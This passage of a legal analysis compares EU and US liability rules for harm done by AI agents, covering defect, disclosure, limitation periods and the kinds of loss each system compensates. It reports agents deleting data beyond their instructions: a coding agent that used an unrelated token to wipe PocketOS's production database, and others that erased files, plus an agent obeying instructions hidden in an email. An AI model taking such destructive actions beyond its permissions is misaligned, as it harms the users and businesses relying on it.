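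In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules. Arba Kokalari, a center-right member, replied that the AI Act, the EU's main AI regulation, already provides a full rulebook. The Act regulates companies but does not give injured people a claim for compensation, so it does not replace liability rules.

### Which companies a claimant can sue

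Article 8 sets out who is liable for a defective product.

| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer, including a company that puts its own name on the product | Whenever the product is defective and causes the harm |
| Manufacturer of a component | If its component made the product defective and became part of it within the product manufacturer's control |
| Company that substantially modifies the product | As a manufacturer, if it acted outside the original manufacturer's control |
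| Importer | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Manufacturer's authorized representative in the EU | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfillment provider, which stores, packs or ships goods | If the manufacturer is outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
| Distributor | If the claimant cannot identify a liable company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of her request |
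| Online platform | Like a distributor, if an average consumer would think that the platform, or a trader under its control, supplied the product |

The claimant can sue the manufacturer, the component's maker and the importer together, and each can be liable for the whole loss. Fulfillment providers, distributors and platforms are the only fallback defendants.

A company can count as a manufacturer through branding alone. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a business selling an agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people even if it is not at fault. A shop that renames a rented chatbot and presents it as its own takes a similar risk.

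The list does not include ordinary deployers. A shop that rents an agent and uses it unchanged is neither its manufacturer nor its distributor, so to recover from the shop, the woman would have to prove that it was careless. (The shop did sell her the heater, but if the heater was faulty from the start, its own manufacturer is an obvious defendant.) Under Article 13(1), the shop's carelessness does not reduce what the agent's provider owes her. If the agent was defective, the provider owes her full compensation and has to recover any share from the shop under national law, whereas in some American states it would pay only its own share.

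The fallbacks fit hosted agents badly because the European Parliament and Council wrote them with physical goods in mind. If an American company sells subscriptions from its own website, there may be no importer, and nobody packs or ships anything. The AI Act requires most non-EU developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, who would probably be liable for a defective model. But another American company that builds an agent on that model may have no representative there. The woman could still sue that company, probably in a German court, but she would then have to enforce any judgment in the United States.

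### When a deployer becomes a manufacturer

A shop that changes an agent may become liable for it as a manufacturer, but only if the change is substantial. Product safety law sometimes sets its own threshold, as the AI Act does for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. Where it doesn't, Article 4(18) says the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. The change must also create a new hazard, change the nature of an existing one or increase the risk.

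Raising the refund limit in the provider's own settings menu would not normally qualify, even if the shop picks a reckless figure, because the provider foresaw that customers would use the setting. A prompt that tells the agent how to greet buyers would not normally qualify either. But a pharmacy chain might fine-tune the returns agent (train it further) on the chain's own records and have it advise customers on whether to stop taking a medicine they want to send back. The purpose and the hazard would both be new, and the developer of a returns agent presumably never assessed them. The pharmacy chain would then be a manufacturer unless the change stayed within the developer's control.

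That exception could matter a great deal because a manufacturer's control includes modifications it authorizes. A deployer that used a fine-tuning tool sold by the developer can argue that the developer consented. The developer will reply that it agreed to fine-tuning in general, but not to medical advice. Recital 18 gives the developer some support because technical possibility is not consent, although that passage concerns connecting components, not retraining. Developers therefore have a reason to list forbidden uses in their terms, and deployers have a reason to read the list before fine-tuning. A deployer that becomes a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that the damage came from a part of the agent its modification did not affect.

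### Agents launched before December 9, 2026

The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026 (Article 2(1)), and the 1985 directive still applies to earlier products (Article 21). The original wording of Article 2(1) was "after 9 December 2026", which would have left products launched on 9 December under neither directive. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date.

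The date is harder to apply to a hosted agent than to a toaster, because the agent is not sold in separate units. Suppose a provider launched its returns agent in June 2026, the shop subscribed in February 2027, and the kitchen burned that March, after the agent had been updated forty times. Article 4(8) defines placing on the market as the first time a product becomes available in the EU. That suggests the agent was placed on the market in June 2026 and the old law applies, so the woman would again have to argue that software is a product.

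She could argue that the shop's subscription was a new product. The Commission's general guidance on product rules offers some support, because it applies the date to each individual item rather than to a whole model line. But on that view, two shops running identical agents on the same day could be under different laws because one signed up earlier.

Her better argument is probably about the updates. Under recitals 39 and 40, a substantially modified product is a new product, which becomes available when the modification happens. The modification can come from a software update or an AI system's continuous learning. If the provider replaced a model that could only suggest relisting with one that relists goods unasked, the agent would very likely come under the new rules. Weekly bug fixes would not have that effect. It is much less clear whether a new model version that does the same job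 a little better, but makes different mistakes, would count as a substantial modification.

The provider has some influence over whether a change counts as substantial, because under the general test a change is not substantial if the initial risk assessment foresaw it. A provider that wrote in June 2026 that its agent would "gradually become more autonomous" might argue for years that it foresaw each later change and that the old law still applies. A court could reasonably reject that argument because the forecast is too vague to count as an assessment of risk.

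The same test affects how long people have to claim. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, and under recital 58 only a substantial modification starts a new period. A person injured in the agent's eleventh year on the market could be too late to claim if it had received only minor updates, even though the provider was still running it every day.

### Progress in the member states

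Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) listed only three countries that had adopted laws implementing the directive: Hungary in December 2025, Lithuania in June 2026 and Croatia in July 2026. Twelve others had drafts, and seven had taken initial steps. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

Germany has since passed its implementing law, which applies from December 9 and expressly covers apps, cloud services and AI systems, as Nicolas reported in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). The Netherlands and Slovakia were also on track to adopt theirs in the fall. Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament by December 4, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

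National laws should end up similar, because Article 3 generally forbids rules that are stricter or looser than the directive, but some differences will survive. Denmark, for example, proposes to keep a rule that once a claimant has proved the defect, the damage and the link between them, the distributor must prove that it did not make the product dangerous. Reed Smith expects disputes over whether the directive allows this.

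If a country is late in adopting the directive into national law, an injured person may have to rely on the old law. The Court of Justice has long held that she cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company if her country has not adopted it. If the kitchen were in Vienna and Austria still had no new law, the court would have to interpret the existing law in line with the directive as far as the existing law's wording allowed. That wording covers movable physical things, so it would be hard to apply to an agent on a distant server. She might then have a better claim against the Austrian state, for missing the deadline, than against the agent's provider.

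## Proving a defect under the EU directive when the agent keeps changing

Suppose the woman in Munich burned her hands in the fire and has sued the agent's provider. Article 10(1) of *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires her to prove that the agent was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. The burns are easy to prove, but the defect is much harder because the provider holds most of the evidence and may have changed the agent several times since the fire.

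### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person "is entitled to expect" or that EU or national law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, rather than what the particular buyer or shop expected. This test is closer to the American consumer-expectations test than to risk-utility balancing, and the article does not require the claimant to identify a safer alternative design. However, German courts often asked under the old law whether a safer design was feasible, and they may continue to do so.

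Under recital 31, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so the provider gains little from stating in its terms that the agent "can make mistakes". The court must also allow for foreseeable misuse, including lapses of concentration, such as when a shopkeeper approves the agent's four-hundredth request of the week without reading it.

Article 7(2) lists circumstances that the court must consider, including the product's ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release. Under recital 32, a manufacturer whose design allows unexpected behavior should remain liable if that behavior causes harm. A provider could argue that nobody foresaw its agent using a manager's access token to approve a listing, but that argument is much weaker under the directive than in a negligence case.

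The court must also consider other products people can be expected to use with the agent. If the agent reads return notes correctly in one inventory system but loses them in another popular one, the provider can't simply blame the second system. The court must consider cybersecurity requirements too, so an agent that follows instructions hidden in a customer's email may be defective even if it works perfectly for honest customers.

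The list also includes recalls and other safety interventions. If the provider pauses the agent after the fire, the court may consider the pause, but under recital 34 the pause does not create a presumption of defect. Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a defect solely because a better version came out later.

A court normally judges a product by the safety people could expect when it reached the market. If the manufacturer keeps control of the product afterward, Article 7(2)(e) requires the court to use the date when that control ended. The provider of a hosted agent still controls it when the damage occurs, so the court should apply the standards of that day. If an agent launched in 2027 caused damage in 2031, its provider could not defend it by showing that it met the expectations of 2027.

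A claimant may also benefit from someone else's lawsuit. Chambers' *Defective by design* explains that in *Boston Scientific* (2015), the Court of Justice held that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own device was faulty. Recital 30 now endorses this approach for products from the same series. It suits hosted agents well, because a thousand shops may run identical software. If a claimant in Hamburg has proved that a version of the agent ignores return notes, the woman in Munich could rely on that finding, unless her shop's settings made a difference.

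### Getting the provider's evidence

Article 9 requires the provider to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. She might offer the fire investigator's report and an email in which the shop confirms that an agent handled the return. An American claimant needs only allegations to obtain disclosure, and can demand much more. The directive limits disclosure to evidence that is at the defendant's disposal and is necessary and proportionate. She could probably obtain the logs of the return, but not the logs of every shop.

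She may not be able to understand raw logs, but under Article 9(6) the court can order the provider to present its evidence in an accessible and understandable form. Recital 42 extends disclosure to documents that the provider must create by compiling what it already holds. The provider might therefore have to write a timeline of the agent's actions instead of handing over two million lines of logs. The provider can also request evidence from her, such as the remains of the heater.

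Trade secrets do not block disclosure, but the court has to take them into account. It can limit who sees a document, restrict attendance at hearings or release only a redacted copy. In their law-firm memo *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, Michot and Kristensen (2026) note that Germany introduced a general secrecy rule for civil cases in 2025, while Italy's measures cover only trade-secret and antitrust cases. In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, an expert opinion for the German parliament, Wagner (2026) calls for an *in camera* procedure, in which the court examines secret evidence in private.

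Michot and Kristensen also warn that disclosure could reach memos written by a company's in-house lawyers. American courts would normally protect these, but German and Italian law mostly does not. A memo about whether to pause the agent after an earlier incident could be very useful to the claimant.

She may still lack the shop's records, which could show whether the first buyer's complaint ever reached the agent. The shop is not a defendant in her claim under the directive, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law. German law has no general discovery, though courts can order the production of particular documents under some rarely used rules.

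### When the court must presume a defect or its effect

Article 10 contains five presumptions, and the defendant can rebut all of them.

| What triggers it | What the court presumes | What the claimant must show | How the provider can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to disclose evidence | Defect | A plausible claim, and that the provider withheld relevant evidence | Show that it had nothing relevant, or prove by other means that the agent was safe |
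| Breach of a mandatory safety rule | Defect | The breach, and that the rule is meant to prevent this kind of damage | Prove that the agent was safe enough despite the breach |
| Obvious malfunction | Defect | That the malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances | Show that the agent worked properly |
| Typical damage | Causal link | The defect, and that it typically causes such damage | Show another cause, such as an employee who relisted the heater by hand |
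| Excessive difficulty of proof | Defect, causal link or both | Why proof is excessively difficult, and that the point in question is likely | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

Wagner points out a contradiction in the directive that affects the second row. Article 7(1) treats a product that lacks the safety required by law as defective, but under Article 10(2)(b) breaking a safety rule only creates a presumption of defect, which the provider can rebut. If Article 7(1) prevails, the provider loses that chance. Wagner thinks the Court of Justice will have to resolve this.

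Recital 46's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. An agent that relists forty heaters in one night, after every buyer had complained of smoke, would probably qualify too, though a single misread note is a less obvious malfunction.

The presumption for excessive difficulty will matter most in AI cases. Recital 48's examples of complexity include machine learning and causal links that a claimant could prove only by explaining an AI system's inner workings. The claimant must argue, but need not prove, that proof is excessively difficult. She must then show that a defect, or its role in the fire, is likely. The directive gives no percentage, but the threshold must be lower than the high probability that national courts often demand. If an expert put the chance of a defect at 60%, a German court would reject the claim without the presumption, because it normally requires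 near certainty. With the presumption, she wins on this point unless the provider proves otherwise.

### What happens when logs are missing

The provider's logs might show whether the agent read the first buyer's note that the heater "smelled of burning". If the provider has these logs and withholds them, the court must presume that the agent was defective. The claimant would still have to connect the defect to the fire. A presumption covers this link when the damage is typical of the defect, but it applies only once a defect "has been established", and it is unclear whether a presumed defect is enough. If it is, withholding the logs could lead the court to presume both the defect and its link to the fire, since a fire is a typical result of relisting burnt heaters.

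The outcome is different if the provider deleted the logs after 30 days, before it had heard of the fire. It can't disclose what it no longer has, so the first presumption probably does not apply. Recital 46 helps a claimant if the product lacked a logging function that the law required. The AI Act requires one for high-risk systems, which include AI that ranks emergency calls but not an ordinary returns agent. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties, as the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes, and the new dates are in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. Even a high-risk agent released in January 2027 without a logging function would therefore not breach those duties on its release day. An agent that recorded everything had the required function, even if its provider deleted the records too soon.

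Incomplete logs are probably the most common problem. Suppose they show that the agent opened the return file and relisted the heater four seconds later, but not what text it received. The agent may have ignored the note, or the shop's form may have dropped it. The claimant could rely on excessive difficulty and ask an expert to show that the agent's failure is the more likely explanation. The provider could respond by running the same version of the agent 1,000 times on the same file with the note included. If the agent holds the heater back in 998 runs, the note probably never arrived. But the provider can run this test only if it has kept the old version. A company that updates its agent every week and archives nothing may be unable to rebut the presumption, even if its agent was safe.

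### Defects that appeared later or that nobody could discover

Under Article 11(1)(c), a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. This makes sense for a heater that a customer rewired. It makes little sense for an agent whose provider can change it every night, so Article 11(2) removes the defense in four situations, as long as the cause was within the manufacturer's control:

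- the defect came from a related service, such as a built-in feed of damaged goods
- it came from software, including updates and upgrades
- it came from the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe
- it came from a substantial modification

If providers were not liable for defects introduced by updates, one could launch a safe agent, make it unsafe with an update the following week and escape liability because the original was safe. The rule on missing updates similarly stops a provider from escaping liability if it does nothing while attackers learn to exploit its agent. Recital 51 specifies that the directive does not itself require anyone to supply updates. It also excuses a manufacturer whose customer failed to install one, but customers of a hosted agent usually don't control whether updates are installed.

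A manufacturer can also escape liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge (Article 11(1)(e)). Under Recital 52, the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible anywhere, so the manufacturer's own ignorance is irrelevant. The manufacturer must prove that the defect was undiscoverable throughout the period in which it controlled the product. If researchers publish a new way to hijack agents in 2029, a provider still running its agent in 2031 can't defend itself by showing that the weakness was undiscoverable in 2027.

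Wagner describes this defense as extremely narrow and knows of no manufacturer that has used it successfully in Germany in 40 years. It would seldom help the manufacturer of an agent that misreads a note. Language models are known to misread some notes, so the defect is discoverable even though nobody can predict which notes a model will misread. Under Article 18, countries that already deny the defense may continue to do so, as Germany does for genetically modified products.

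### An agent released in 2027 that causes injury in 2031

Suppose the provider launches its returns agent on January 11, 2027. On June 5, 2028, it replaces the model, which could only suggest relisting goods, with one that relists them without being asked. The provider had not foreseen this in its original risk assessment, so the change is a substantial modification. The Munich fire happens on March 10, 2031, while the provider is still running the agent.

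The new directive applies because the agent launched after December 8, 2026. The court applies the standards of March 2031 to the version that relisted the heater. The provider cannot defend itself by showing that the January 2027 version was harmless. If the flaw was introduced in June 2028, it existed when the modified product reached the market. If it was introduced in a later update, Article 11(2) still rules out the defense.

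The claimant has three years to sue, counted from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company (Article 16). She knows about her burns on March 10, 2031. On May 19 the shop tells her that an agent relisted the heater, and it names the agent's provider. On September 15 a consultant finds that the agent ignores return notes. She would argue that the three years start that day, which gives her until September 15, 2034. The provider would argue that she should have suspected a defect in May, which would give her only until May 19, 2034.

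A separate ten-year limit applies regardless of what she knew. Under Article 17, it runs from the day the substantially modified product became available, so she must sue by June 5, 2038. Without the modification, the limit would have been January 11, 2037. Someone burned in February 2038 could claim only because of the 2028 change, and would have only until June 5 to sue. If an injury is slow to appear, such as lung disease from the smoke, the limit can extend to 25 years, or June 5, 2053.

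Now suppose the provider gives up control on September 3, 2029, by handing the software to the shop. The shop runs it on its own servers, and the provider can no longer send updates.

| Question | Provider keeps control | Provider gives up control in 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Which date's safety standards apply? | March 2031 | September 2029 |
| Is it liable for a flaw from the June 2028 change? | Yes | Yes |
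| Is it liable for a flaw from its own update in March 2029? | Yes | Yes |
| Is it liable for a flaw the shop adds in 2030? | Yes, if it consented to the change | Probably not, unless it consented |
| Is it liable for a flaw that nobody could have discovered before 2030? | Yes | No |
| When does the ten-year limit end? | June 5, 2038 | June 5, 2038 |

Giving up control protects the provider against later changes and discoveries, but not against flaws it had already introduced. The provider must actually give up control, and keeping an update channel counts as control even if nobody uses it. The handover contract also matters, because a license that invites the shop to modify the software could amount to consent to those changes.

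The June 2028 change has a clear date, but an agent may also change gradually as it learns during use, and then there may be no single day on which a new ten-year period could start. For high-risk systems, Recital 128 of the AI Act does not count changes through learning as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them before release. A high-risk agent that learned exactly as planned would therefore keep its original ten-year limit.

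### Are the presumptions too generous?

German business groups think the reform goes too far. The Federation of German Industries argues in the German parliament's lobbying register (Lobbyregister, 2026) that the reform upsets a balanced system, creates legal uncertainty and invites abusive lawsuits. It wants courts to read the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets more strongly. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry objected to the disclosure rules on grounds of procedural fairness in an opinion to the Bundestag (2026).

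Wagner replies that such complaints come too late and that companies should have made them in Brussels, because Germany has to implement the directive and may not correct it. Wagner is right about the law, and the Bundestag passed the German act in October, but the presumptions may still be unfair.

European courts had begun making defects easier to prove before the new directive. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), the Court of Justice let national courts infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective and had caused harm, even without scientific consensus. Chambers calls the ruling a precursor to the new presumptions. Article 10 goes further, though, by requiring courts to presume a defect once its conditions are met. *Sanofi Pasteur* allowed judges to draw inferences from the evidence but did not let them treat a fixed set of facts as automatic proof.

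Another argument for the presumption for excessive difficulty is that it leads to fewer mistakes. In 100 claims where a defect is 60% likely, about 60 of the agents were defective. A court that demands near certainty rejects every claim and makes about 60 mistakes, while a court that presumes a defect accepts every claim and makes about 40, or fewer if some providers can rebut the presumption. This assumes that the 60% is accurate and that wrongly making a company pay is no worse than wrongly denying a victim compensation. Business groups would dispute the second assumption.

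The complaint that "excessive difficulties" is vague seems stronger. Recital 48 describes the condition so broadly that most claims about AI will meet it. So in practice the result will depend on whether a defect is "likely", which the directive does not define either. Michot and Kristensen add that the directive leaves open what counts as evidence or as failing to disclose it. They think differences between national courts may encourage claimants to sue in the most favorable country.

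The cost to small firms is probably the most serious objection. The Bundesrat (2026), which represents Germany's state governments, pointed to the financial burden on manufacturers, especially those that make components. Januschewsky, who builds his own tools with an AI coding agent and is about to test his first app with other users, considers the new liability more relevant than the AI Act for small software businesses. Michot and Kristensen advise companies to keep thorough records of design, testing, monitoring and corrections. A one-person firm can't spread the cost of this over thousands of customers as a large provider can, and the directive does not exempt small firms from claims by injured people.

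The limits on disclosure help a little, since a court must consider cost and effort before ordering a firm to rework its evidence. Storing an agent's logs is also cheap compared with testing it properly. But a small firm may still need insurance, and it is unclear what insurers will charge to cover an agent that changes every week. The European Commission must evaluate the directive's costs and benefits, including the availability of product liability insurance, by December 9, 2030.

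## Lost money and deleted data: one incident under each set of rules

Proving a defect does not guarantee compensation, because the law covers only certain kinds of loss. Burned hands and a burned kitchen qualify in both the United States and the EU. A business harmed by an agent is more likely to lose data, staff time or income, for which compensation is much more limited in both systems.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

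PocketOS is a small company whose software helps car rental firms manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On April 24, 2026, a coding agent was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS kept its data with the cloud host Railway.

The founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. After running into a credential problem, the agent used an access token from an unrelated file to delete a storage volume. Crane had created the token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the agent's command without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups stored in the same volume. The newest copy Crane could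 find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived at rental firms to pick up cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Railway restored the data on Sunday. Its chief executive, Jake Cooper, said his team did so within 30 minutes of his getting in touch with Crane (Leib, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, 2026). The recovery was apparently complete (Tom's Hardware, *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*, 2026). PocketOS's loss was therefore about two days' use of its data and a good deal of labor.

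Cooper attributed the deletion to a "rogue customer AI" with a token that gave it full permissions, and to an old part of Railway's system that lacked a safeguard. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by his colleague Abdelwahab, explains that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. Railway has since added the delay to the API. Crane blamed Cursor for failing to enforce the protections it advertised, but blamed Railway even more. ABC News asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either.

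Crane wrote that he had contacted lawyers, but no claim for compensation has become public. There could still have been a private one, since Cursor's terms required binding arbitration, which is usually confidential, until August 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026). No court has ruled on these facts, so who would win can only be inferred from general rules and older cases.

### The economic loss rule

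The main obstacle in the United States is the economic loss rule, under which tort law usually does not compensate purely financial loss. In 1965, two years after *Greenman*, the Supreme Court of California applied it in *Seely v. White Motor Co.* to a trucker whose new truck bounced so violently that he lost business. Justice Traynor, writing for the court, let him recover under the manufacturer's warranty but held that strict liability did not extend to lost profits. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), after faulty ship turbines had damaged only themselves.

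One reason for the rule is that the buyer and seller can decide in their contract who bears the financial risk. A business can pay more for a stronger promise, buy insurance or keep its own backups. It also knows much better than the seller what a failure would cost. Cursor cannot easily tell whether a lost weekend would cost a customer $500 or $5 million. This reason is less convincing when a small firm has to click to accept standard terms, although it can still buy insurance and keep backups.

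The other reason is that financial losses spread widely. After a gas leak near Los Angeles drove thousands of residents from their homes, local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's supreme court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), partly because it saw no sensible place to cut off liability. If the rental firms could sue over PocketOS's database, a traveler who missed a wedding because no car was available might want to sue as well.

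The rule has several exceptions:

- A claimant can recover financial losses that result from an injury or from damage to property other than the defective product. If an agent's mistake burns down a shop, the owner can claim the income lost during rebuilding.
- Many states allow claims for fraud, and some for careless false statements. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a manufacturer recovered from a supplier that had falsely certified its parts.
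- Professionals such as lawyers and accountants can owe their clients a duty to avoid financial harm.
- Some courts recognize a special relationship outside any contract. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), a restaurant in an airport could sue a contractor whose delays in renovating the premises had cost it business, although the airport's owner had hired him.

### Whether deleted data is damaged property

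PocketOS's best argument is that its database was property and that the agent damaged it. American courts have not settled whether data counts as property, and much of the case law concerns insurance policies. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming in a power cut as physical damage. In *Ward General v. Employers Fire* (2003), a California appeals court took a narrower view, holding that a company that lost its database through human error had suffered no "direct physical loss". Both courts were interpreting policy wording, so neither ruling decides what tort law protects.

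New York's highest court came closer in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007). An insurance agent had lost access to emails and customer data on a leased computer system, and the court held that conversion, the tort of wrongfully taking control of someone's property, can apply to electronic records. But conversion requires an intentional act, and nobody at Cursor or Railway meant to take anything.

It makes sense to treat data as property here, because a database costs money to build and deleting the only copy destroys it as thoroughly as a fire destroys a filing cabinet. Even so, a business might lose a tort claim over deleted data. Michigan's supreme court held in *Neibarger v. Universal Cooperatives* (1992) that the economic loss rule barred tort claims by dairy farmers whose milking equipment had harmed their cows, because commercial buyers could have foreseen that risk when they made the contract.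 The buyer of a coding agent can foresee data loss at least as easily.

### PocketOS's claims in tort

A strict product liability claim would probably fail, although the evidence of a defect is unusually good. Railway already used a reasonable alternative design on its website, a 48-hour delay. Cursor's agent performed the harmful step itself, which strengthens the argument that it is a product, but Railway could argue that it rents out storage as a service. The claim is weakest on loss, because PocketOS would need a court to treat the data as property and the two days without it as damage.

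The evidence of carelessness is also strong, at least against Railway. On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another customer wiped its production data with the same command and asked for help on Railway's forum. A Railway employee replied in the thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), that the API bypassed the safeguard and deleted volumes immediately and permanently. Railway therefore knew about the gap, and copying an existing delay to the API would probably have cost little. The later fix helps PocketOS less, because American courts generally do not admit such repairs as proof of negligence or a defect.

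Railway could answer that its documentation warned of permanent deletion and that PocketOS had been careless too. PocketOS left a powerful token on a developer's machine and had no recent backup of its own elsewhere. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted. Abdelwahab replied that tokens with narrower permissions existed, though he conceded that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. A jury might reduce the award to account for PocketOS's carelessness.

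But a negligence claim would probably never reach a jury, because the economic loss rule applies most strictly between parties to a contract. The rental firms have no contract with Cursor or Railway, so they could try to rely on *J'Aire*. Their claim would be weaker than the one in that case, because the contractor there was renovating one particular restaurant, while Cursor and Railway had probably never heard of the rental firms.

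### What the contracts allow

Contract law does compensate financial loss, so it is PocketOS's most natural route. The difficulty is that providers write their terms to avoid paying.

Under Cursor's *Terms of Service*, a customer who turns on automatic execution, which lets the agent run code unsupervised, accepts "all risks associated with the execution of automatically generated code". If PocketOS had turned the feature on, this clause alone could defeat most of its claim. If it had not, and the agent ran the command without approval anyway, Cursor would have to rely on broader wording. The version of the terms dated September 3, 2026, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, makes customers responsible for evaluating the agent's suggestions and for all risks of using them. Cursor disclaims all liability for features still in testing, and does the same in its *Master Services Agreement*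 with business customers.

Anthropic's consumer terms make customers responsible for all activity under their accounts. That clearly covers a customer who lends someone a password, but less clearly covers files an agent deletes against the customer's wishes, because the clause doesn't specifically address mistakes by the model. Anthropic probably had no contract with PocketOS covering this incident anyway, if PocketOS bought access to Claude through Cursor.

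Software contracts also commonly cap liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year and exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. Suppose the weekend cost PocketOS $30,000, and the company had paid its provider $2,400 in the past 12 months. The cap would limit its claim to $2,400. If a court classed the whole $30,000 as indirect loss, PocketOS would get nothing.

Unless Crane can prove fraud or gross negligence, his best way around such terms is probably to claim that Cursor's advertising misrepresented the product. He quotes Cursor's documentation as describing guardrails that "can stop" commands that would destroy production systems, but "can stop" is a weaker promise than "will stop". The likely result is a small payment or a private settlement. Cursor's current terms also give customers only one year to bring federal claims, in courts in two Texas counties.

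### Losses the EU directive covers

If PocketOS were a German company, its claim under the EU directive would fail at the outset because only natural persons can claim. It would also fail on the type of loss. Article 6 of the European Union's directive limits compensation to three kinds of damage:

- **Death and personal injury.** This includes medically recognized harm to psychological health. Under recital 21 a doctor must certify the harm, and it must affect the person's general health. Depression after an accident can qualify, but a few bad nights probably do not.
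- **Damage to property.** The directive excludes the defective product itself, a larger product that a defective component ruins, and property that the owner uses only for work.
- **Destruction or corruption of data.** The directive excludes data that the owner uses for work.

Someone who suffers one of these harms can also recover the resulting financial losses, such as lost wages, and, if national law provides it, compensation for pain and suffering. Purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination are not grounds for a claim by themselves.

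The directive covers property used for both work and private life, but not data used for both. Suppose a self-employed translator uses one laptop for work and family. She can claim for the laptop if a defective agent makes it overheat and destroys it, but she gets nothing for her calendar if the agent deletes it, because it holds client deadlines as well as dentist appointments. The European Union's legislators explained in recital 22 that they wanted to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits. That aim is understandable, but the rule leaves out many self-employed people who keep work and personal data in one account.

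*Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports that on November 4, 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages, and it deleted his syllabus and a year of lecture notes. He could not claim under the directive either, even though he is a natural person, because he used the files for work. He also recovered them from Dropbox, and under recital 20, data that the owner can restore for free does not automatically amount to a financial loss. PocketOS would face this problem too.

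PocketOS could still sue under national law. If German law governed the contract, its contract claim might do better than it would in Texas, because German courts review standard terms even between businesses and are reluctant to let a company exclude liability for gross negligence. A tort claim would be harder. At least one German appeals court has treated deleting files as damage to the disk that held them, but PocketOS rented space on someone else's disk.

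### Deleted photographs and an injured patient

The prospects change considerably if the victim is a private person. Suppose an agent that tidies online storage deletes a man's only copies of 12,000 family photographs. Or suppose a hospital's records agent deletes a patient's penicillin allergy from her file, and she spends a month in intensive care after a doctor prescribes the drug. The likely results, which are again inferences, are:

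| Route | PocketOS's database | Family photographs | Injured patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US strict product liability | Probably fails | Uncertain, because the photographs may not count as property | Can succeed if the agent is a defective product |
| US negligence | Probably fails | Uncertain for the same reason | Can succeed against the provider, the hospital or both |
| Contract | A small payment at most | Depends on whether a court enforces the disclaimer | No contract with the provider, so its cap does not bind her |
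| EU directive | Fails | Covers recovery costs | Covers the injury and resulting losses |

The owner of the photographs could support his claim with *Mieske v. Bartell Drug Co.* (1979), in which a shop in Washington State lost 32 reels of a family's home movies. The shop relied on a receipt that limited its liability to the cost of the film. The state's supreme court refused to enforce the limit and upheld an award of $7,500, based on the films' value to the family, excluding sentimental value. The films were physical objects, though, so the owner would have to persuade a court to treat digital files the same way.

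In the EU, his photographs are clearly covered as private data, and a disclaimer cannot defeat his claim. The weak part of his claim is the amount of damages. If a recovery firm charges €900 to restore the files, he can claim that amount. If nobody can restore them, his loss is mostly sentimental, and German law generally awards nothing for grief over lost belongings. A court could also reduce his award if it thought he was at fault for keeping no backup.

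The economic loss rule no longer matters for the patient, and she can claim lost wages along with her medical bills. The hard questions are the usual ones about defect, carelessness and causation. The provider would argue that a nurse should have asked about allergies. That argument might reduce the provider's share of the liability in some American states, but not under the directive.

The hospital may have spent $200,000 rebuilding its records after the same deletion. It could not recover that money under the directive, and in the United States it would face the same obstacles as PocketOS.

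### Businesses without a product liability claim

Most of the harm agents do to businesses may therefore fall outside product liability on both sides of the Atlantic. Nobody seems to have counted incidents by type of loss, but deletions keep happening. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent erased 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds in September 2026. Cross adds that the agent's instructions were to change only a test copy. Unwanted purchases, such as the Davos sponsorship an agent arranged for Sebastian Heyneman, are also purely financial losses. If providers rarely pay for such losses, they have less reason to spend money preventing them.

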